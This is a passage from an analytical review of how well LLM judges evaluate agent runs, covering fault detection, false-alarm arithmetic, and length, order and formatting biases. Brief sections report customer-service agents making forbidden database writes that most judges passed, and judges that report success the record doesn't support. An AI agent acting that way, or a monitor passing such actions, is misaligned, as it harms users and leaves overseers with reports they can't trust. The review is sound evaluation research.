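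These runs had six steps. On 30-step runs of a text-game agent, each with one injected fault, Xu and Gao found that Claude Sonnet 5 identified the faulty step 57% of the time. When it wasn't shown the agent's written reasoning, it did so only about 15% of the time, so the reasoning was essential in that setting, unlike in the clinical one.

Natural mistakes in long runs are harder still to find. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in real agent runs and asked six models to find it. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed programming runs but named the exact step in only 22% of them and came within three steps in 49%. No model named the exact step in more than 27% of runs on programming tasks or 32% on terminal tasks.

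Rahman and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 70% for programming and 88% for terminal tasks, and conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. A judge that flagged every run as a failure would score almost as well, about 68% and 86%, because 51% of the programming runs and 75% of the terminal runs had failed. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the correct programming runs and 80% of the correct terminal runs. Paired discrimination can't be calculated here because natural failures have no clean parents, but GPT-5.5 flagged failed runs more often than correct ones by only about 27 percentage points for programming and 18 for terminal tasks.

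Recent models also did poorly on injected faults in *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of research agents. A language model created each fault by editing one step or passage, and two annotators confirmed it. The judge scored the original and the damaged copy separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 53% of the faults in tool use and 19% of those in reasoning. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 51% and 37%. Equal scores counted as failures, so a judge using a coarse scale could detect a small fault and still fail. The results therefore aren't comparable with Mohammadi's, but they give little reason to assume that a stronger model will detect damage reliably on a harder task.

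### When faults are rare

Three-quarters of Mohammadi's test trajectories were faulty. In ordinary use most runs are likely to be correct, which gives a judge many more chances to raise a false alarm. What matters to the person reading the flags is precision, the share of flags that are right:

precision = (recall × fault rate) / (recall × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate))

If 500 of 10,000 runs (5%) are faulty, the step-checking judge, with its recall of 85.7%, would flag about 428 of them. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, and if its true false-alarm rate were zero, every flag would be correct.

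But 100 runs are too few to establish that. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 independent runs is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. The 95% confidence interval extends up to an f of about 3.6%, where this chance drops to 2.5%. At that rate the judge would wrongly flag about 344 of the 9,500 correct runs, so only 428 of its 772 flags, or 55%, would be right.

| Judge | Share of flags that were right in the test set | Share if 5% of runs are faulty |
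|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, checks steps | 100% | 100%, or 55% at the upper limit for false alarms |
| Qwen 14B, majority of three | over 99% | 82% |
| Qwen 14B, reply only | 85% | 9% |
| Llama 8B, checks steps | 75% | 5% |

To be confident that at least 90% of the step-checking judge's flags were right at this fault rate, a developer would need to see no false alarms in about 735 clean runs. A script can produce that many cheaply. Its runs all follow the same six steps, however, and a real agent's correct runs vary more, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher than any number of scripted runs would suggest. (Mohammadi also ran 60 episodes with a language model as the agent, a better guide on this point.)

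For the strongest judge in the clinical study, precision would be 63% if 5% of runs were faulty and 25% if 1% were.

At a given fault rate, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, so a change that raises recall can still lower precision if it raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect invented citations, a cautious rule-based checker caught 82% of the invented citations with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Language models that could search several databases caught 97% to 99%, but raised false alarms on 43% to 48% of genuine citations, because they tended to flag a citation as soon as one database had no record of it. If 2% of citations were invented, about a quarter of the checker's flags would be right, compared with about 4% of the language models'.

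### False alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem in production. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 judges that evaluate the text the company's products write for teachers and students. Each judge checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. The judges evaluate classroom material rather than agent trajectories, but the same arithmetic applies.

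Over six months the company's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined the reported failures and did not confirm 94% of them. Those 94% weren't necessarily false alarms, since the second model can also be wrong. A vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy judge also cut the pass rate from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff spent time establishing that the products hadn't changed.

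The team made three changes. It ran many of the judges up to five times and raised an alert only if every run reported a failure, it chose the model for each judge separately, and it rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear, material failures counted. It then compared the old and new judges on 2,482 synthetic cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
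| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The old judges raised a false alarm in roughly 8% of about 52,000 checks (21 judges on 2,482 cases), which is not an especially high rate. But real failures were much rarer, and even the 43 confirmed later amount to fewer than one in a thousand checks.

People checked the flags, so the precision figures rest on human labels. They read all 88 later flags, but for the earlier 4,002 they first used fixed rules to dismiss common kinds of false alarm, then read only the rest. Those rules may have dismissed some real failures, which could partly explain why confirmed failures rose in number while flags fell.

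A judge that flags less often might also miss real failures, so the team wrote 570 cases with blatant failures, and the new judges caught all of them. The study didn't test less obvious failures or show which of the three changes helped most. Requiring several runs to agree can reduce false alarms, but Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised none on the clean runs, so voting could not have reduced them there. Rohlfs and colleagues also adjusted their judges on the same 2,482 cases used for the comparison, so precision on new cases may be lower than 48.9%.

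## Testing whether length, order or formatting changes the verdict

Damaging a correct trajectory shows whether a judge changes its verdict when it should. An invariance test measures how often the verdict changes when it shouldn't. The developer alters something irrelevant, such as the order of two candidates or the spacing of the text, and counts the changed verdicts, which doesn't require knowing which verdict is right.

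### Padding a trajectory with repeated steps

KC defines trajectory-length bias as how often a judge prefers the longer trajectory when it is the reference padded with redundant repeated steps. A judge that picks the padded run in 12 of 40 comparisons has a bias of 0.30. Guessing would give 0.50, so only a figure above that shows a preference for length. A judge that always picked the shorter run would get zero, so a zero doesn't prove good judgment.

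The padding should repeat only calls that read data, such as `lookup_order`. The last call in the refund run is `issue_refund`, and repeating it would pay the customer twice. A judge might reject that copy because of the double payment, but the test would count the rejection as resistance to length. Even a repeated lookup could be useful if it came after the payment, as a check that the refund went through. The extra lookup is safer directly after the original one, where it returns the same result and serves no purpose.

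The same padding can test a judge that reads one run at a time, but whether the score should stay the same depends on the rubric. If the judge only has to decide whether the agent followed the refund procedure, an extra lookup shouldn't change the score. The rubric in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct run 5 points if it has no redundant calls and 4 if it has one or two, so a judge using it should take off a point for the padding.

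Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 9 of 100 correct runs after they are padded with extra steps. Some of these changes may be random, so the developer should also run the judge twice on the unpadded runs. If 3 verdicts change between those two readings, the padding accounts for roughly 6 of the 9. The developer should pad faulty runs too, since a fault may be harder to find among extra steps. If a judge flagged 80 of 100 faulty runs but only 60 of their padded copies, a test on correct runs alone would not reveal the drop.

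### Length effects in agent runs

Few if any published studies appear to have run this padding test on agent trajectories. Most of the available evidence consists of correlations between length and score, but long runs may deserve their lower scores, since agents that get lost take more steps. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, grouped 1,600 runs from each of nine models by number of actions. Success generally fell as runs got longer, and weaker models more often produced long runs that never reached a valid final state. Only two of the benchmark's seven scoring functions use a judge, so judge bias against long runs is unlikely to explain the pattern.

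Looking only at successful runs removes that explanation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports results for the successful runs in AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled web-agent runs. The table shows the share of these successful runs that each judge recognized as successful.

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
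|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

These judges wrongly failed 12% to 16% of the short successful runs and 52% to 82% of the long ones. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore look much worse than it is. Correcting for the judge's average error rate doesn't solve this, because the error rate differs so much between short and long runs. When an analysis corrected each agent's success rate using error rates from the other agents, the results ranged from about 10 percentage points too high to 19 too low.

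The figures don't prove that length caused the errors, because long runs may come from harder tasks, or their success may be less obvious from the record. Ameur and colleagues took the figures from an earlier analysis without rerunning it. They preregistered an experiment that would show judges different renderings of the same trajectory, but had not run it by November 2026.

If judges usually fail to recognize success in long trajectories, taking a majority vote over repeated readings could make the problem worse. For example, if a judge has an 18% chance of recognizing each long success and its errors are independent between readings, a majority vote over three readings would identify only about 9% of them.

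Wang and colleagues found signs of a bias in the other direction. They asked judges to choose between two trajectories, including on tasks where no tool would help. Judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls over one that answered directly, which they call "effort bias". Judges also tended to reward an agent for retrying a failed call, even if it repeated the call unchanged. Both findings come from reading the judges' errors, and the paper gives no rate for either. A developer could measure effort bias by adding an irrelevant lookup to a run that needed none and checking whether the verdict changes.

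A judge can also become less accurate on long inputs without preferring longer or shorter trajectories. In the same experiments, accuracy dropped sharply once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several evaluators did worse than guessing. The LLM judges' accuracy fell faster than that of models that scored each trajectory separately, possibly because the judges had to read two whole trajectories at once. When runs were grouped by number of turns, the LLM judges did worst on the shortest, averaging 60.2% on runs of up to five turns, 71.8% on runs of 16 to 20, and 65.8% on runs of more than 30. Different kinds of task dominate at different lengths, which may explain some of this pattern.

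### Length preferences in written answers

Researchers have measured length bias more directly on written answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that its direction depends on the judge. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer version, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, each of the five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. Telling every judge to favor short answers would therefore correct the bias of some judges and worsen that of others.

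In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges for length bias by adding a fixed, harmless string of text to answers. The bias was 0.547 for the very small Qwen3 1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Better judges were less biased, but all eight showed some bias.

Chatbot benchmarks dealt with this problem before agents became common. In 2024, AlpacaEval added a statistical adjustment to its scores that estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. Applying that correction to agents would be risky. If agents take more steps when they are failing, adjusting for length would remove part of a real difference in quality.

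### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two trajectories may favor the first or the second because of its position. *BabelJudge* runs the comparisons in both orders and calculates two figures. Position bias is the rate at which the reference wins when it comes first, minus the rate at which it wins when it comes second. Order consistency is the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders.

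Position bias can be zero even if the order often decides the verdict. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of trajectories, seeing each pair in both orders. In 20 pairs it picks whichever trajectory is shown first both times, and in another 20 it picks whichever is shown second. The two tendencies cancel, so position bias is zero, but order consistency is only 0.60 because the judge's choice changed with the order in 40 pairs.

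Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04 for five judges, but that figure doesn't establish how often their verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped. This is one reason not to rely on position bias alone. Yang and colleagues counted reversals on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's. More accurate judges tended to have fewer reversals, with a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges, though this comes from one dataset and mostly from two model families.

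Wang and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This keeps a judge's preference for one position from favoring either candidate, but it doesn't make individual verdicts more trustworthy. If a developer needs a verdict on a particular pair and the verdict changes with the order, it is safest to treat the result as inconclusive.

### One score for accuracy, order and length

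*BabelJudge* combines these measurements into a reliability score:

reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2 × length bias − 1))

The first bracket rewards a judge for picking the reference and for doing so consistently. The other two reduce the score if the judge favors a position or prefers padded text. For Qwen2.5 7B judging written answers in English, the measurements were:

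- accuracy 0.815
- order consistency 0.630
- position bias 0.070
- length bias 0.075

The first bracket is 0.489 + 0.252, or 0.741. The position bracket is 1 − 0.056, or 0.944. The length bracket is 1, because 2 × 0.075 − 1 is negative and the formula replaces negative values with zero. Their product is 0.700.

The length penalty applies only when the judge prefers padded text more than half the time, which is a length bias above 0.50. The score falls by 14% at a length bias of 0.60 and by 70% at 1.00. Choosing padded text also lowers accuracy, but padding is only one of five edits in the text benchmark. A judge that was perfect on the other four, and consistently chose the padded text in half of the padding pairs, would still score 0.94. If length matters, it is therefore worth checking the length bias separately.

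A judge that picked at random would score about 0.50 rather than zero, with accuracy and order consistency also about 0.50. A judge that always answered "A" would score only 0.06, because its order consistency would be zero and its position bias 1. KC suggests a minimum score of 0.65 for using a judge in production, but the paper doesn't test whether judges above that minimum are good enough for any particular purpose.

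### Results in four languages

KC took ten reference answers in each language and damaged each in five ways at two levels of severity, which gave 100 pairs and 200 comparisons per language.

| Language | Accuracy | Position bias | Order consistency | Length bias | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.070 | 0.630 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.090 | 0.670 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
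| Arabic | 0.770 | −0.040 | 0.640 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | −0.080 | 0.480 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

In the paper's table, mean reliability is 0.665 and Swahili's reliability is 16.4 points below Hindi's, but the text gives 0.614 and 23 points. This affects the paper's argument that raw accuracy understates the gap between languages, because the accuracy gap is 17.5 points, slightly larger than the reliability gap in the table.

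If the judge never answered "tie", which fits the published figures, they also reveal what it did with the 100 pairs in each language:

| Language | Reference in both orders | Damaged copy in both orders | First answer in both orders | Second answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63 | 0 | 22 | 15 |
| Hindi | 67 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Arabic | 59 | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Swahili | 40 | 8 | 22 | 30 |

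In Swahili, position decided the verdict in 52 of 100 pairs, although the position bias was only −0.080. The table also casts doubt on KC's conclusion that longer, redundant text misled the judge more often in Hindi than in English. In Hindi, the judge never chose a damaged copy in both orders, so each of its ten choices of a padded answer reversed when the order changed. The judge may have followed position because it couldn't tell the padded answer from the original, which is a different weakness from preferring length.

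Each length figure is based on only 40 comparisons, all made from ten reference answers per language, so the difference between English and Hindi is 3 choices against 10. The reference answers may also differ in subject and difficulty between languages. One of the edits removes capitalized and other name-like words, but Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so it may have changed little or nothing in those languages. If it left the two answers identical, the judge could tell them apart only by position. Because the only judge was a single 7B model, the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of how judges perform in these languages.

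### Layout, paraphrase and length in the RAND tests

Dev and colleagues used their Judge Reliability Harness to test whether layout, wording and length affect how judges score written text. The texts were student essays from Persuade, which judges grade from 1 to 6, and answers to harmful requests from HarmBench and FORTRESS, which mostly need a yes-or-no verdict. The layout tests changed only blank lines, spaces within lines or indentation. Other tests paraphrased the text, or made it longer or shorter without changing its meaning. The table gives average scores for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

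| Edit | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact duplicates) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |

These percentages are the share of verdicts that matched a target label, not the share that stayed the same. If a judge gave an essay the same wrong grade before and after reformatting, the verdict would not count as a match, even though the formatting had no effect. The right baseline is therefore the percentage for exact duplicates.

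Against that baseline, the results are mixed. On Persuade, the judges scored higher on five of the six edited versions than on the duplicates, so their low scores there aren't evidence that formatting disrupted them. On HarmBench, all three layout changes lowered the score, by 6 to 18 points. On FORTRESS, layout changes lowered it by at most 11 points, but paraphrasing lowered it by 26 and lengthening by 18. Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disrupts judges more than rewording does, which fits the HarmBench results but not the FORTRESS ones. They report using ten samples per test, so one sample can move a judge's score by ten points, and many of these differences could be chance.

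The researchers didn't run these tests on agent transcripts, which they used only to test fault detection. A developer can run them by changing the indentation of tool results or the order of their fields. *BabelJudge*'s package can also show a judge either a compact list of calls or a full trace. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the two tests more than formatting, because the compact list leaves out the agent's thoughts.

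Visible formatting may matter more than spacing. Soumik measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges, mostly favoring Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose. An agent could therefore gain points by formatting its final reply, even if its tool calls were no better. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends giving each criterion, such as accuracy or tone, to a separate judge, so that polished formatting is less likely to raise scores on other criteria. This might help, and a developer can check whether it does by formatting the same reply in two ways and comparing the accuracy scores.

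### Why stability needs a test of fault detection beside it

A judge that gives every run the same verdict passes any invariance test that presents runs one at a time. The Llama 3.1 8B judge flagged nearly all of Mohammadi's trajectories, so it would probably get a near-perfect score on such a test.

Showing each pair in both orders detects a judge that always answers "A", but not one that always answers "tie". *BabelJudge*'s accuracy formula excludes ties, so a judge could answer "tie" on 98 of 100 pairs, pick the reference in the other two, and get a reliability score of 1.00. If ties counted as misses, its accuracy would be 0.02 and its score about 0.41.

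The RAND results include a less extreme case on FORTRESS. The judges matched the target label on 83% of exact duplicates, a higher share than on the other two text benchmarks. But when the researchers rewrote answers to reverse the correct verdict, the judges were right on only 50%, compared with 63% on HarmBench. The duplicates alone would have suggested that these judges worked best on FORTRESS.

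According to Lagonsin, Google's October 2026 guidance recommends scoring the same output several times and treating large variation as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. But a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pass this check. The guidance also recommends comparison with human experts, which could reveal this bias, but a team without human labels would have to test the judge by padding answers and inserting faults instead.

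*AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about videos, compares scores across judge models and prompts and also tests whether a judge needs to see evidence. For 50 questions, its developers wrote trajectories that confidently state the correct answer and give plausible reasoning but contain no tool calls or observations. The judge scores each one by the same milestones as the agent's real trajectory for that question. A judge that gave both the same score would be stable, but it would be rewarding confident prose instead of the agent's work.

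## Checking a judge against programs and final states

Code can check some things about an agent's run, such as whether the agent called the expected tools or left the database in the right state. On tasks that code can check, a developer can count how often a judge's verdicts match the code's results, and treat the count as evidence of how well the judge does on tasks that code can't check. The agents made the mistakes in these runs themselves, so the mistakes show no traces of editing.

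The method assumes the code is right and that the judge makes similar errors on both kinds of task. The count also needs a baseline because a judge that passes everything will match the code on every correct run.

### Six judges and one scoring program

In August 2026, Verma and colleagues compared six judges with the program that computes their four partial scores. They started with 3,808 records, each with a request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference of two to five calls. Each request had an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions were less explicit about what the user wanted, but the reference stayed the same.

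Five models planned the calls: SmolLM3 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4. The program scored each plan, and the six judges each scored it twice, once with the reference in the prompt and once without it. The judges were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The study covers 321,648 combinations of plan and judge.

The measure is alignment, which is one minus the gap between the two scores. The table shows the published figures averaged over all judges and agents. Its last column is for a hypothetical judge that always gives a score of 1.

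| Difficulty | Judges with the reference | Judges without it | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Hard | 80.9% | 78.6% | 75.5% |

Alignment fell from easy to hard tasks by about 8 points when judges had the reference and 12 when they didn't. Verma and colleagues conclude that judges become less reliable as tasks get harder, about 1.5 times faster without a reference. But the imaginary judge loses more than 13 points. Agents make more mistakes on hard tasks, which lowers the alignment of any judge that mostly answers 1. The fall is therefore weak evidence that hard tasks were more difficult for the judges to assess.

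### How much a judge that always answers 1 would score

In the study, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% on hard tasks without a reference, whatever their size. Verma and colleagues call this a structural ceiling that a more capable model can't overcome.

A judge that always answers 1 helps to test this claim. If the program gives a plan 0.75, the gap is 0.25 and the alignment is 0.75. Averaged over many plans, the imaginary judge's alignment equals the agent's mean score from the program, which the paper reports:

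| Agent | Range of the six judges | Average of the six | Always 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 70.6% | 65.5% | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 79.5% | 72.9% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.3% | 84.5% | −0.2 |

All six judges fall within the 77–82% band for only two of the five agents. Individual figures range from 69.0% to 84.6% and depend much more on the agent than on the judge.

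On average, always answering 1 gives 75.5% and the real judges reached 78.6%, so the agents' own scores explain about 96% of the judges' alignment. Put another way, the judges covered 3.1 of the 24.5 points between the imaginary judge and perfect alignment, or 13%. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans they covered none. (The differences are approximate, because averaging over task types in another way can shift the published figures by up to 1.5 points.)

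The prompt encouraged this behaviour by telling judges that scores "MUST default to 1.0" unless they found a clear structural violation. Verma and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the hard tasks with a default of 0.5. Alignment rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3 3B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, but by at most 1 point for the other three agents. Verma and colleagues take the small gains to confirm that task difficulty causes the ceiling for capable agents. But with the new prompt, the judges scored 80.0% on GPT-5.4's plans, 7.1 points above the imaginary judge, and 84.7% on Llama 3.3 70B's, only 0.2 points above it. Both agents are capable, so a single ceiling set by task difficulty doesn't describe the results well.

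Some of the shortfall in alignment comes from the test setup. The judges used a coarse three-point scale and were prompted to assess only whether the order of the calls was logical, so a judge that correctly accepted a harmless change of order got a lower alignment score.

### Right, wrong and missing references

Giving the judge the correct answer raised QwQ-32B's average alignment from 85.6% to 89.1%, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Most of Gemini's loss was in judging the order of the calls, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

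The paper gives two conflicting explanations for this. Its main text says that judges penalize harmless departures from the reference order, though the program penalizes those too. Its case studies show Gemini giving scores that are too high. In one, an agent had to estimate bacterial growth in cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life, but skipped the last step. Gemini gave the order of the calls full marks when the reference was in its prompt and 0.5 when it wasn't, though the fault it cited was a repeated call, not the missing one.

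To find out how judges use a reference, Verma and colleagues replaced it with one from a different task. They tested two judges on Llama 3.3 70B's plans:

| Judge | Difficulty | Right reference | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | easy | 90.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | medium | 86.4% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | hard | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
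| QwQ-32B | easy | 96.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B | medium | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B | hard | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

They conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference and that QwQ reasons independently when the reference makes no sense. The first conclusion is doubtful. A reference from another task would usually list different tools, so if Gemini had compared the plan with it, Gemini would have found almost everything wrong and its alignment would have collapsed. Its alignment fell but did not collapse, and the fall may be due to wording, which also differs between the prompts with and without a reference.

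The paper gives two different scores for QwQ on hard tasks, and the conclusion about QwQ depends on which is correct. QwQ scored 84.6% with the right reference in this experiment, but the main results list 87.5% for the same agent and difficulty. If 87.5% is correct, QwQ benefited from a right reference and ignored a wrong one, but if 84.6% is correct, it made almost no use of either.

Developers can run the same test on their own judges without labels by swapping references between tasks. If the scores barely change, the judge isn't comparing the calls with the reference.

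### Reasoning, temperature and a jury of judges

Several common ways of improving a judge made little difference:

- Turning QwQ-32B's written reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons.
- Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed Qwen3 32B's alignment by at most 0.6 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by at most 0.25.
- A jury that combined all six judges scored 79.5% on hard tasks without a reference, while GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.8%.

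Reasoning or a jury may still be useful despite these results. All the judges had instructions to prefer a score of 1, and a judge that follows them has little room to change its score, however long it reasons. The instructions also help explain why two judges gave the same score 92.6% of the time when they had no reference. The temperature result is based on averages over thousands of plans, where changes in opposite directions would cancel out, so it doesn't show that individual scores were stable.

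Prompt format mattered more. When Qwen3 32B judged Llama 3.3 70B with a separate rubric for each score, its alignment was 4.8 to 6.5 points higher than with a short open-ended prompt. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3 3B, the rubrics raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

Training a model specifically for judging didn't help either. Prometheus 2, one such model, scored only 58% to 62% on hard tasks without a reference, well below the imaginary judge's average.

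How scores are counted can also change which judge looks best. When Verma and colleagues converted the scores to pass or fail, they counted every 0.5 as agreeing with the program, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 100%. GPT-OSS-20B, which often gave 0.5, rose to first place with 97.0%.

### Final states in 2,160 customer-service runs

*AgentJudgeBench* compares judges with a program that reads planned calls. Im's study of November 2026 compares them with what agents did to a database. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, carried out 90 tasks from τ²-bench, 50 for an airline and 40 for a shop. They did each task three times under each of four conditions, one without safeguards and three with added checks before the agent could change any data. Four evaluators scored the resulting 2,160 runs:

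- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with the expected ones.
- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- A second version of this judge also reads the company's policy.
- A simple rule passes a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, or left it alone when it didn't.

The rule doesn't use a language model, but it does use one fact from the benchmark's answer key: whether the task called for a change to the database.

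The judge without the policy is the one that repeated its verdict on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. The published counts reveal where they disagreed:

| | Benchmark passes | Benchmark fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1,136 | 929 |
| Judge fails | 17 | 78 |

The judge passed 92% of the runs that the benchmark failed. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with the benchmark 53.4% of the time, so reading the transcripts raised agreement by less than three percentage points. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the benchmark is about 0.07. The 98.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because the judge passed about 95% of runs, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with that pass rate would match about 90% of the time.

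### Who caught the forbidden writes

Comparing the judge with the benchmark can't show which is right, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. They agreed on 84% of runs about whether the task was handled correctly (kappa 0.69) and on 75% about the decision to change data (kappa 0.48), and settled their differences by discussion.

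In 53 of these runs, the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data. Eleven of the 53 were forbidden writes, in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused. Im also tested two stronger judges on the 120 runs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All the judges in this table read the full transcripts:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
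|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

Im emphasizes that the simple rule caught all 11 forbidden writes while most judges missed nearly all of them. The judges' failure is real, but the definition of a forbidden write guaranteed the rule's success. The rule flags every change that the answer key didn't expect, and a run counted as a forbidden write only if the agent had made such a change and the annotators rejected its decision.

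The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test, and the rule missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the agent made an expected change but got the content or the timing wrong. In the refund example, the rule would pass an agent that paid $4,000, or one that paid $40 without checking eligibility. GPT-5.6 Sol caught ten more wrong decisions than the rule but also raised nine more false alarms on fully correct runs.

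Giving Sol the policy raised its flag rate on wrong decisions from 64% to 96%, but it also raised its flag rate on correct runs from 20% to 73% (40 of 55). The difference between the two rates fell from 44 points to 23. A team that looked only at the forbidden writes would have thought the policy had fixed the judge. The policy changed little for the two weaker judges.

Im deliberately sampled many runs on which the evaluators disagreed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary runs. After correcting for the sampling, Im estimates how often each evaluator agreed with the annotators on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The benchmark agreed with them on 81.8% of runs, the simple rule on 76.6%, Sol without the policy on 73.7% and GPT-4.1 mini on 60.4%. Always answering "yes" would have agreed on 56.8%. The gap between Sol and the rule could be due to chance, and Sol is a generation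 behind the strongest models of late 2026.

As a safeguard in the experiment, a model checked before each change whether the evidence supported it, but forbidden writes didn't fall significantly from their rate of 11.1% without safeguards. In one run that Im traced, the model kept rejecting a valid order change because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The software had passed on only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status came at character 950. A judge's input could be cut off in the same way, and reading the exact text it receives would reveal this without any labels.

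### Where the program itself is wrong

A perfect judge will disagree with a program wherever the program is wrong. To measure how often programs are wrong, Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 agent runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, including the 200 BFCL runs discussed earlier. The experts read the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final reply, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

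| Benchmark | How it scores | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | database and reply checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL version 4 | call and state comparison | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| All four | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

In eight of the 11 errors on τ²-bench, the program failed a run that the experts accepted. In one, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered 708 dollars, but the program searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In the other three, the program passed a failed run. One customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a person without returning anything. The expected database was also unchanged, so the agent passed.

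Besides making the overly strict comparisons mentioned earlier, BFCL's program sometimes stopped a run before the agent could correct itself. On the benchmarks that use judges, some judges scored only the final answer, and some reported success that the record didn't support.

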